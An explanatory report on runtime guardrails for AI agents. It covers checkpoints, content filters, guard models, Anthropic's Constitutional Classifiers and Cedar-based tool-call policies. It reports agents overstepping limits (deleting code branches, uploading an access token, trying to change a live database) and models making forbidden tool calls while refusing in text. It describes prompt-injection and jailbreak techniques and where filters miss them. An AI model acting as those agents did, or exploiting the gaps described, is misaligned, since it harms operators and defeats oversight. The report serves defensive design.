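# Runtime guardrails and shared policies for production AI agents: what they block, how they are configured and where they fail

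## What is a runtime guardrail and where does it act?

A runtime guardrail is a check around a working AI agent that can stop, change or delay the agent's inputs, outputs or next action. An agent here means a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out through a tool, and the result returns to the model as text before it chooses again. Each request to run a tool, known as a tool call, is a short structured message with the tool's name and its arguments, such as an order number and a sum of money. The guardrail runs outside the model, and its decision holds regardless of what the model writes.

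Chatbot operators already filtered user input and model output. Tools add risk because a bad tool call can spend money or delete a file. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theoretical paper, therefore focuses on actions. It describes a guardrail as a check on the agent's proposed action that can refuse, alter or escalate it before it runs.

For example, an online shop might have a customer-service agent that reads messages and uses one tool to look up orders and another to issue refunds. The shop's rule is that a refund goes only to the customer who placed the order and never exceeds the price paid. A customer writes that the $60 kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

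### One refund, four checkpoints

Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building agents, lists four points where a check can sit: the user's input, the proposed tool call, the tool's response and the final output. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, the manual for a rival framework, covers the same four. The Agent Control Specification, an open format for runtime policies that Microsoft also publishes, has eight, adding points before and after each model call and at the start and end of a session.

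The first checkpoint covers only the customer's message. A check here can stop the agent before it does anything, but there is little information to base the decision on. For example, a request to refund order 4417 reads the same whether the order belongs to the writer or to a stranger. However, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a page of the manual for its agent toolkit, input checks start alongside the agent by default to save time, so a tool may already have run when the check fails. Developers can instead make the agent wait for the check to finish.

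The agent then proposes its first tool call, a lookup of order 4417, and later a second, the refund. (The middle two checkpoints repeat on every turn of the loop.) Suppose the model garbles the amount and proposes $600. The checkpoint before the call runs is the last chance to block the refund before the shop loses the money. The proposed call specifies a tool, an order and an amount, so a check can compare the $600 with the $60 on the order if it has been given the order record. Some rules also need the history of earlier calls. One of Ray's examples is a daily cap on total transfers to any one recipient, which can't be enforced by looking at a single call. In the Agent Control Specification, the program that runs the agent therefore sends a snapshot of the session with each proposed call, which can include earlier calls and approvals.

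Developers can attach this check to the tool itself. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends doing so for any tool with a side effect, because in a chain of agents the input check runs only for the first agent and the output check only for the last. Alternatively, developers can put the check in a gateway, a network point outside the agent's code that its tool calls pass through. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway in which a policy engine (software that applies formal rules) allows or blocks each request before it reaches the tool. Either way, the check covers only the calls that go through it. For instance, the tool checks in OpenAI's toolkit apply to developer-defined functions but not to the built-in tools for running shell commands or operating a computer.

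The third checkpoint comes after the tool has run and before its result reaches the model. For the lookup, the result is an order record with a price, a date and perhaps a free-text delivery note. A check here can keep the text from the model or mark it as suspect, but it cannot undo the call. That hardly matters for a lookup, but it matters for a refund, which has already been issued by this point.

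Prompt injection is text that tries to replace the agent's instructions with somebody else's. In direct injection the user types this text, and in indirect injection somebody hides it in material that the agent reads, such as the delivery note. Guardrails check results to catch the indirect form. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the problem to the models themselves, which enforce no security boundary between a developer's instructions and untrusted content in the same prompt. In August 2026, practitioners surveyed by OWASP, a software-security foundation, ranked prompt injection as the top risk of language-model applications for the third year in a row, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that few incidents are on record.

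The last checkpoint is the reply. A check there can still catch another customer's address or a promise that the shop will not honour, but it cannot recover a refund that the agent has already paid. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe a system that Uber runs in production with checks on input and output only. They acknowledge that the output check may stop a bad reply produced by an attack, while the actions in between go uninspected. A refund agent with only those two checks could pay out $600 and then have the message announcing it blocked. If the agent sends its reply in pieces, the check can also come too late for the reply itself. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that holds each piece until the scan finishes, and a faster one in which the customer may read unsuitable text before the scan detects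 it.

Teams can easily leave the middle two checkpoints, tool calls and tool results, without a guardrail. In Foundry, scanning at both is still a preview feature and runs only if someone configures it. A guardrail assigned to an agent also completely replaces the one on its underlying model, so the model's protections do not carry over.

### Neighbouring controls

Guardrails share the work with training, written instructions, access permissions and sandboxes, and people often confuse them.

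Training reduces the number of bad actions a model proposes but doesn't eliminate them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the guardrail in the company's coding agent and cites cases from an internal log. The agent deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to a model too eager to help. It also lists honest mistakes, prompt injection and a model with its own goals as causes of dangerous actions. The remedy at the checkpoint is the same for each cause, because a $600 refund on a $60 kettle breaks the shop's rule whatever led the model to propose it.

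A developer can also put the rule about refunds in the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. The model will usually follow the rule, but Microsoft calls such instructions useful and unenforceable, because they reach the model in the same stream of text as the customer's message, the delivery note and anything an attacker has inserted.

Access permissions determine which credentials can reach which systems. The refund agent needs a credential that can issue refunds, but the payment system will accept that credential for a wrong refund too. Microsoft gives the example of a token for the chat service Slack, which is safe for posting a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Classic access control can't take into account what the agent has read. The distinction between permissions and guardrails is becoming less clear, though. The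 AWS gateway applies rules written in a language designed for access control, but those rules can refer to the arguments of a call and to earlier events in the session, so whether to call them permissions or guardrails is mostly a matter of preference.

A sandbox isolates the agent's surroundings to contain any damage, which suits an agent that writes and tests code. It does little for an agent that issues refunds, because a refund has to take effect outside the sandbox. Anthropic describes the same limitation for any task that needs network access. The other controls are still useful. For sensitive security work, OpenAI recommends separate limits on files, network and identity in addition to a check on each call.

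### The verdicts

A guardrail can allow an item, block it, rewrite it or ask a human. These options vary slightly between products. The Agent Control Specification adds a warning, and Pydantic adds an instruction for the agent to try again.

Blocking can stop a single call or the whole run. OpenAI's toolkit can do either, and when it refuses a single call, it returns a message to the agent, which carries on. Anthropic's coding agent normally receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and turns to the user. Rewriting mostly means masking data, such as a card number in a reply. Cutting the $600 to $60 would also be a rewrite, but the guardrail would then be determining how much the customer gets.

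When the verdict is to ask a human, the run pauses before the tool executes. In OpenAI's toolkit, the application can store the paused run, wait for an answer and resume from the same place. How well this protects against a bad refund depends on how closely the human looks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding task while the researchers replaced one approval prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, and the testers weren't risking their own code, so a clerk who is responsible for the shop's money may refuse more often. These caveats don't as easily explain why refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.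 In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits. The shop would do better to send its staff a few large refunds than every small one.

### Counting the errors

A guardrail can make two kinds of error. It can miss a violation, or it can stop a legitimate message or action, which is a false block. The miss rate is the share of violations that it allows, and the false-block rate is the share of legitimate messages and actions that it stops. Ray defines these rates as conditional probabilities, the chance of no flag given a violation and the chance of a flag given no violation. Anthropic calls them the false-negative and false-positive rates, and Pal and colleagues call them the false-approved and false-blocked rates.

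Neither the miss rate nor the false-block rate gives the share of blocks that are wrong. Suppose the refund agent makes 10,000 tool calls, 100 of which are violations, and the guardrail misses 10% of the violations and blocks 2% of the legitimate calls.

| | Stopped | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate calls | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All calls | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

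The guardrail catches nine violations in ten and leaves 98% of honest calls alone. Still, 198 of its 288 blocks, about two thirds, are wrong, because there are 99 legitimate calls for every violation and 2% of a very large group outnumbers 90% of a small one. If v is the share of violations among all calls, m the miss rate and f the false-block rate, then

share of blocks that are right = v(1 − m) / [v(1 − m) + (1 − v)f]

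which comes to 0.009 / 0.0288, or 31%. Halving the miss rate barely helps: 68% of blocks would still be wrong, against 69% before. Halving the false-block rate brings the figure down to 52%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for computer security. He imagined a small installation that logged a million records a day, twenty of them produced by two break-ins. For two thirds of its alarms to be genuine, even a detector that caught all twenty could flag only one in 100,000 innocent records. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate was the limiting factor for such systems, and he expected staff to learn to ignore a detector that was usually wrong.

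Tests of guardrails often hide this effect because they contain far more attacks than real traffic does. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. The paper's own detector ranked a random hijacked session as more suspicious than a random clean one 88% of the time, but with hijacks at 2% of sessions, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. That detector reviews sessions after the fact, while a guardrail has to decide beforehand, but the same formula applies to both. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) also reports that 89% of a prompt injection detector's alarms are right when one input in ten is an attack, but only 7% are right when one in a thousand is.

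Lowering one of the two rates also tends to raise the other. The check in Anthropic's coding agent has a fast, deliberately cautious first stage that wrongly stopped 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 6.6% of a set of real dangerous actions. Adding a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first one flags cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The set of dangerous actions held only 52, so the true two-stage miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. If the measured two-stage rates held for the shop's 10,000 calls, the check would stop 83 violations and block about 40 legitimate calls, so about a third of its blocks would be wrong.

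How much a wrong block matters depends on what the agent can do next. The coding agent usually needs only one retry, since there tends to be another way to do the job. The refund agent has no other way to pay a customer, so each wrong block leaves someone waiting for a member of staff, and each violation the guardrail misses loses money. Whether stopping 90 violations justifies 198 delays depends on the size of the refunds, which neither rate measures.

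## How do content filters decide what to block?

A content filter checks whether a piece of text belongs to an unwanted category, such as violence, personal data or prompt attacks. Methods range from comparing spelling to having a language model label the text, and most products combine several.

### Four ways to classify a message

The simplest filter blocks any reply that contains a listed term exactly as written. A shop might list its competitors' names, for example. For data with a fixed format, the operator writes a regular expression, which describes a pattern of characters, such as sixteen digits in groups of four for a card number. Matching is fast, and anyone can see why it blocked something. But it compares only characters, so it misses a misspelt insult and may block a sixteen-digit parcel number.

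Embedding similarity gets closer to meaning. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The operator stores vectors for some example messages, say fifty ways of asking for investment advice. For each new message, the filter computes the cosine of the angle between its vector a and each stored vector b,

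cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

and takes the highest value as the score. Adding an example extends the filter without any training. The weakness is that a shared topic can look like a shared purpose. "How do I report a fraudulent refund?" and "How do I get a fraudulent refund?" are likely to end up close together.

A fine-tuned classifier can learn that difference. Developers take a language model, usually a small one, and train it further on messages that people or other models have labelled, until it gives high scores to violations and low scores to everything else. The classifier's categories are fixed at training, so if the shop wants a new one, somebody has to collect examples and train it again.

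A guard model takes a message and a written list of categories and generates a label, typically "safe", or "unsafe" with the relevant category. *ToolSafe* (2026) credits Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, with pioneering this design. Because the list is part of the input, an operator can reword a category without retraining the model, although the model may handle a category poorly if its training contained nothing similar.

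A guard model's label also has a number behind it. Before a language model writes a word, it gives every candidate a raw score called a logit. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, score guard models by the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe". If z is that difference and only these two labels are considered, the probability of "unsafe" is 1 / (1 + e^−z).

### One message, two thresholds

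Except for exact matching, each design produces a score and compares it with a threshold to decide whether to block a message. Suppose a customer writes "Whoever packed this kettle should be shot" and the filter gives the message a violence score of 0.65. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks the message. With a threshold of 0.8, the message reaches the agent. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) tests its guard model with a threshold of 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses, so a sentence scoring 0.65 would count as a violation from a customer but not from the agent. Raising the threshold blocks fewer harmless messages but lets more harmful ones through, and lowering it does the opposite. Reducing both errors requires more accurate scores.

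Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, the filtering service of the cloud provider AWS, gives operators levels instead of numbers. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that the service rates its confidence that a message belongs to each category as none, low, medium or high, and that the operator chooses a filter strength from the same four levels. A stronger filter blocks at lower confidence, so low strength blocks only high-confidence detections, while high strength blocks low-confidence ones as well. If the kettle message rates medium for violence, it passes at low strength but is blocked at medium. Confidence measures how likely a message is to belong to a category, not how severe it is, so a mild but unmistakable insult can rate higher than a veiled threat.

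### What a cloud product filters

AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six kinds of filter.

| Filter | What it is meant to catch | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct, prompt attacks | Confidence level against filter strength |
| Denied topics | Subjects the operator rules out, such as illegal investment advice | The operator's definition of the topic |
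| Words | Profanity, competitors' names, other listed phrases | Exact match |
| Sensitive information | Addresses, dates of birth, social security numbers | Probabilistic detection, plus the operator's regular expressions |
| Contextual grounding | Answers that the source does not support or that miss the question | Comparison with the source and the question |
| Automated reasoning | Answers that conflict with stated rules | Logical rules |

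The grounding check looks for errors that no harm category covers. If the shop's returns page gives customers 30 days and the agent writes 60, the reply is harmless but wrong. The check can catch this only if it has the returns page to compare with, and if the page is out of date, a wrong answer that matches it will pass.

Operators can set different filter strengths for prompts and responses. They can also choose whether to block detected content or only record it, according to AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*. The filters don't check the model's reasoning text, and only the higher of two service tiers covers harmful content in code comments, variable names and text strings. AWS's *Create your guardrail* also warns that blocked content appears as plain text in the model's invocation logs if the operator has turned them on, so a card number that the filter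 kept out of a reply can still end up in a log.

### Guard models since Llama Guard

Meta's later versions of Llama Guard expanded its categories, and other developers extended the design. *Opir* (2026) describes PolyGuard, trained on 1.91 million samples in 17 languages; IBM's Granite Guardian, which added grounding checks; and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard (2025).

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filters from 17 developers. None of the three researchers works for a guardrail vendor. On requests that were plainly harmful or plainly harmless, the largest Qwen3Guard model caught 94.9% of 1,100 harmful requests and blocked none of 300 harmless ones, taking 0.19 seconds per request. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose model that the researchers prompted to spot harm, caught 93.5% of the harmful requests and blocked 0.3% of the harmless ones. The difference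 in detection was not statistically significant, but the general-purpose model took almost four times as long, so the main advantage of a specialised guard at this task is speed.

The test found no false blocks in 300 requests, but it left out borderline requests, and with a sample that size the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. When violations are rare, a 1% rate is enough to make most blocks wrong.

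The specialised filters did much worse on harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Half of the specialised detectors wrongly flagged more than 50% of these requests, while the median for general models was 14%. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 95.3% of the real jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless imitations. Waibl and colleagues conclude that such detectors react to how a request is worded, not to what is requested. An operator who wants to stop anything worded like a jailbreak might count those flags as correct. Two specialised detectors outperformed the general models on prompt injection. One of them, PIGuard, caught 92.1% with a false-block rate of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. However, the researchers had prompted the general models to look for harm, not injection.

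Developers usually report F1 instead of two error rates. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of violations caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In its developers' tests, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open guard model released in July with only 0.8 billion parameters, averages 90.9 out of 100 across seven test sets, 3.9 points ahead of the next-best open guard. But this average depends heavily on which tests it includes. *RealGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores for Llama Guard 4 ranging from 51 on ToxicChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, to 98 on SimpleSafetyTests. HaloGuard's lowest score is also on ToxicChat, and it scores 100 on SimpleSafetyTests.

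A single F1 figure also doesn't show which kind of error a filter makes. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), another developer's comparison, reports missed violations and false blocks separately. On three groups of tests, Llama Guard 4 missed 38%, 16% and 69% of violations, with false-block rates of 7%, 24% and 5%. Its miss rate was lowest on the group where its false-block rate was highest. Qwen3Guard's largest model missed 8%, 15% and 26%, with false-block rates of 5% or less.

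Test sets can favour a particular family of models. In the first run of *BELLS-O*, a small Mistral model came out far ahead, with a detection rate of about 97%, but an uncensored Mistral model had written some of the test messages. After the researchers had another model rephrase those messages, the rate fell to 94%, and no other filter's score changed much.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are fine-tuned classifiers whose training data comes from a written rulebook. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) built them to stop jailbreaks used to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The rulebook, called a constitution, lists both permitted and forbidden subjects. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

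A language model without safety training writes questions and answers, some that the rulebook allows and some that it forbids. The team creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques, then trains one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The output classifier updates its score after every token (a word or part of a word) and cuts off the reply once the score passes a threshold. To change the policy, the team edits the rulebook and generates new data.

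Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype model guarded by classifiers. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. The prototype refused too many legitimate requests for everyday use, so Anthropic trained a more lenient version. In automated tests, the model with classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a field.

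*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Attackers had learned to scatter a request across harmless-looking fragments or have the model answer in code words, so that neither the input nor the output looked suspicious by itself. The new classifier therefore judges the reply together with the prompt. This made it more robust but took 50% more compute, so the team looked for a first check that needed little compute.

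They settled on a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model computes anyway as it writes. At each token the probe gives a probability of harm

p = σ(W · ψ + b)

where ψ is the vector of the model's internal activations, training sets W and b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the team puts the cost at about 377,000 operations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Averaging over neighbouring tokens keeps a single odd word from stopping a reply.

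When the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange. The final score combines the two logits:

z = 0.55 z(probe) + 0.45 z(classifier)

For example, a probe logit of 2 and a classifier logit of −3 combine to −0.25, so the second stage can cancel a false alarm from the first.

Anthropic ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, without enforcing its decisions. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The team compares four systems and defines a "serious bypass" as an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

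| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Share of live traffic refused | Serious bypasses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

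The clearest gain is in computing overhead, which would be less than 1% for the new system if the 2025 design in this table had the original overhead of 23.7%. The new system refused 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.073% for Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design. That is a smaller improvement than their comparison with the 0.38% reported in 2025, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The evidence on bypasses is encouraging but thin, since the team found one in 198,000 attempts and the old rate would have produced about four.

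Even so, 0.05% is very low. The figure includes all flagged traffic, even any real attacks, so the false-block rate is unlikely to be higher. But few companies could copy the design, because the probe needs access to the model's internals, which a customer renting the model doesn't have, and Anthropic doesn't sell the classifiers separately.

### Does a filter for harmful text recognise a harmful action?

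The call to refund $600 on a $60 kettle is wrong, but it contains nothing hateful, violent or obscene. In a similar example from Jiao and Anderson, a user asks an agent to review an invoice and the agent pays it. The payment names the right supplier and amount, but the user never authorised it.

One study tested whether guard models can detect an unsafe tool call when the tool's description is missing information. It used pairs of agent transcripts with identical messages and final actions, which differed only in whether the description was missing that information. Three open guard models ranked the unsafe transcript above the safe one no more often than chance. When the transcripts differed in openly harmful content instead, the models ranked over 70% of pairs correctly. Calling a tool with missing information is a narrow kind of unsafe action, so this doesn't prove that guard models miss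 every unsafe call.

The guard models did represent the distinction internally. A simple linear readout of their activations ranked up to 94% of the tool pairs correctly. Probes trained on six sets of labelled transcripts reached an average F1 of 80.7 over safe and unsafe cases, compared with 62.3 for the best open guard. However, on kinds of transcript it had not trained on, the basic probe's lead shrank to 62.6 against 61.1.

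*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general-purpose models and 7 specialised guards on records of tool calls. Their accuracy correlated strongly (0.79) with skill at handling structured data such as JSON, the usual format for tool calls, but almost not at all with resistance to jailbreaks. The general-purpose models consistently beat the specialised guards. Text filters perform even worse when a harmful task is split into steps. In *AgentHazard* (2026), the Qwen3Guard models flagged only 15% to 17% of such tasks, even when given every step.

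Some developers have trained guards on tool calls, but these guards can be sensitive to how the calls are formatted. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) rewrote tool calls as shell commands, the typed instructions that coding agents often use, without changing what the calls did. False-block rates rose by 21 to 47 percentage points for four of the five specialised agent guards. TS-Guard, for example, went from blocking 7.8% of legitimate calls to 29%. Rates barely changed for the fifth, StepGuard, and for the strongest general-purpose models. A guard's score on neatly formatted calls is therefore a poor guide to its performance behind a coding agent. A forty-line program that converts the commands back into the usual format removes the problem for these simple cases, but not for arbitrary code.

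The agent's own text is also a poor guide to its actions. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models mock tools in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals, finance and law. Each field had two legitimate scenarios as controls and seven in which a user sought forbidden data, five of them using a jailbreak technique. They varied the system prompt (neutral, stressing safety, or urging tool use), the wording of the request and the level of enforcement, and repeated each combination three times, for 17,420 usable runs. Fixed code determined whether a tool call was forbidden, and pattern matching determined whether the final reply was a refusal.

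With the neutral prompt, five of the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 21% to 33% of the runs that sought forbidden data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided them in 80%, largely because it often called no tool. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%. The safety prompt helped every model, but in 219 runs, about one in twenty, the model still made a forbidden call and refused the request in its final reply. A filter that checks only the reply would find nothing to block in such runs. The worst case was GPT-5.2 with the prompt that urged tool use, where 211 of 266 refusals came with a forbidden call.

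The mock tools returned data without a login, which makes forbidden calls easier than in a real system. In some of the 219 runs, the model may have looked up the data and then decided not to share it, although the lookup itself was forbidden. The study measures the models' own refusals, not external filters, so it is only indirect evidence about text filters. Yu (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, found the same split in simulated financial transactions, where two models that kept every rule in text broke the rules in up to 85% of cases once they had tools.

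*RAIL Guard* (2026) tested a check that looked only at the agents' text. It reduced unsafe tool calls from 10.6% to 8.1%, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.060). Claude Sonnet 4.6 was an exception. Its rate was lower with the text check (2.4%) than with a check before each action (6.8%), because when it refused in text, it usually made no tool call either.

In a third of their runs, Cartagena and Teixeira also put fixed rules between the models and the tools. With the neutral prompt, the rules cut the share of runs with personal data in the reply by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models attempted forbidden tool calls about as often as they did without the rules, although the test could have missed a change of less than roughly ten points.

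## How do fixed rules control an agent's tool calls?

A fixed rule checks a proposed tool call against exact conditions, such as which tool the agent is calling, for whom and with what arguments. For example, it can check whether a refund is above $500. Unlike a content filter, which has to estimate, a fixed rule always gives the same verdict on the same facts, so it is predictable and easy to audit. The verdict can still be wrong if the rule is written incorrectly or given incorrect facts.

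*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) announced AgentCore Policy, the policy engine at AWS's gateway. Operators write its rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for access control. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains why the rules belong outside both the agent and its tools. Checks in each tool's code are sturdier than a system prompt, but they become hard to audit once a company has many tools.

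### How Cedar reaches a verdict

Every Cedar policy either permits or forbids something. It specifies a principal (the identity making the request), an action (usually one tool) and a resource (here, the gateway). It can also have conditions, introduced by "when" or "unless", that refer to the call's arguments or to the user's login token. For each request, the engine works through three steps:

1. If any forbid policy matches, deny the request.
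2. Otherwise, if at least one permit policy matches, allow it.
3. Otherwise, deny it.

Step 3 denies by default, so if the shop gives its agent a new tool for issuing store credit, the agent can't use it until somebody writes a permit.

Under step 1, a forbid always overrides a permit, regardless of the order of the policies. Suppose the shop permits refunds below $500 and forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. A $60 refund on a 100-day-old order matches both policies, so the engine denies it. If the shop exempted faulty goods from the forbid, refunds for them would still need a matching permit.

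When the agent asks for a list of tools, the gateway also leaves out any that the policies would always block.

A Cedar condition can use facts from the login token, which comes from the identity system and can't be altered by the model, and from the arguments, which the model supplies and may get wrong. In one of AWS's examples, a 90-day limit on refunds reads the order date from the arguments, so an agent that supplies the wrong date could get an old order refunded. The shop's rule that a refund never exceeds the price paid has the same problem, because a price supplied by the agent may be as wrong as the refund amount. A flat $500 cap avoids this problem and would stop the $600 refund on the $60 kettle, but it would allow a $400 refund on the same kettle.

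### The $500 refund

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains an example policy for a refund tool. The example starts with two requirements in English: only the user John can process refunds, and refunds are limited to "$500 or less". The Cedar policy has these parts.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Effect | Permit |
| Principal | A user who has signed in through OAuth, a common login standard |
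| Action | The refund tool's function for processing refunds |
| Resource | The refund gateway |
| Condition | The token's username is "John", and `context.input.amount < 500` |

Suppose John's agent proposes a refund of exactly $500. The English requirement allows it, but the code, as the page stood in April 2026, permits only amounts less than $500. The permit therefore doesn't match, and because no other policy applies, the engine denies the refund by default. AWS's explanation under the code also gives the limit as less than $500.

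The engine enforces the rule exactly as written, so it wrongly refuses every $500 refund John tries to make. Changing `<` to `<=` fixes the problem.

This mistake is minor and errs on the side of caution, but other equally small ones would be worse. If the refund tool took amounts in cents, a limit of 500 would refuse every refund of $5 or more. If the author typed `>` instead of `<`, the engine would allow only refunds above $500. Testing the policy with $499, $500 and $501 would expose all three mistakes, as long as the tester checked the results against the English requirement rather than the code.

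### Drafting and checking rules

Many people who know a company's rules can't write Cedar, so AgentCore lets an administrator describe a rule in plain English and has a language model draft the policy. The system then checks the draft against a schema, a description of the available tools and their parameters, to catch references to a tool or argument that doesn't exist. Next, a program called Cedar Analysis translates the policy into a mathematical formula and applies automated reasoning, which can prove a statement about all possible requests without testing each one. The system uses any errors to correct the draft.

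AWS gives examples of faults that the analysis can find:

- A permit requires a customer's tier to be Gold and Platinum at the same time. The author meant "or", and as written the policy can never allow anything.
- A permit covers discounts on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which is every order.
- One policy permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers, while another forbids refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. The forbid wins, so the permit has no effect.

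The conflict in the last example appears only when the policies are combined, so the system analyses the whole set when an operator attaches it to a gateway. If it finds an error, it blocks the attachment and describes the error.

The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, a policy permits bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. Someone then edits the exception so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 items. This narrows the exception, so the new policy permits more discounts, even though the added condition makes it look stricter. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that the old policy would have refused. Cedar Analysis labels the new version "more permissive".

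None of these checks would flag the $500 mistake. The refund policy refers to a real tool, allows some requests, refuses others and conflicts with nothing. Cedar Analysis could prove that the version with `<=` permits more than the version with `<`, but it cannot determine which one John's employer wanted. AWS says the automatic checks significantly improve the accuracy of drafted policies, though it gives no figures.

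A prover can find this kind of mistake if somebody also states what the rule should achieve. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a framework for proving that rules in another language, the Common Expression Language, are correct. Google argues that unit tests can't cover every possible input, so a policy that an AI has fitted to the existing tests may fail badly in production. If the shop stated separately that John may refund any amount up to and including $500, a prover could produce $500 as a counterexample. The prover can still miss a mistake if the author misreads the requirement and writes the same error into both the rule and the statement.

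A team can also check a rule against past tool calls. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a service, available in preview, in which a language model drafts policies from a company's procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning flags conflicting rules and any way the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. Before a team accepts a change, it can see which recorded calls the new rule would have blocked. This would reveal the mistake only if the log included a legitimate $500 refund and someone reviewing the blocked calls recognised it.

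NVIDIA is adopting the policy language Cedar for OpenShell, its system for running agents in sandboxes. According to NVIDIA, a supervisor outside each agent's workload checks outgoing requests and can allow a read while blocking a write through the same interface. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives three reasons for the choice: decidable policy comparison, an open industry standard and a path to temporal policies, which are rules about the order and timing of events. Policy comparison is decidable if an algorithm can always determine whether one policy permits anything that another does not.

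A proof is useful when an agent's permissions change while it works, a case Watson (2026) discusses in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*. A reviewer who gets requests for wider network access every few minutes may stop reading them closely, as people do with approval prompts. A proof can at least separate the requests that stay within an approved boundary from those that go beyond it.

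### Rules about earlier calls

Cedar evaluates each request separately. It can cap a refund at $500, but it can't stop an agent from issuing ten $500 refunds to the same customer, because the tenth request looks just like the first. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* describes Dogwood, a language AWS released in 2026 to address this limitation. Dogwood adds conditions that can query a log of the agent's earlier calls and their results. The interpreter runs the query and passes the result to Cedar as an extra fact about the current request, which Cedar then evaluates as usual. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, requests are still denied by default, and a forbid rule still overrides a permit rule.

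A condition can depend on whether something happened within a given period, how many times it happened, how many different values it involved or what the amounts add up to. It can also depend on whether something has remained true since an earlier event. AWS notes that a Dogwood policy in AgentCore can also use a content filter's score as a condition.

AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of an agent that sells shares. The policy permits a sale only if an approval call in the past hour returned a positive answer for the same resource, stock and number of shares.

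| Proposed sale | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 100 shares in A at 10:40 | Allow | A matching approval is 40 minutes old |
| 150 shares in A at 10:40 | Deny | The number differs |
| 100 shares in B at 10:40 | Deny | The stock differs |
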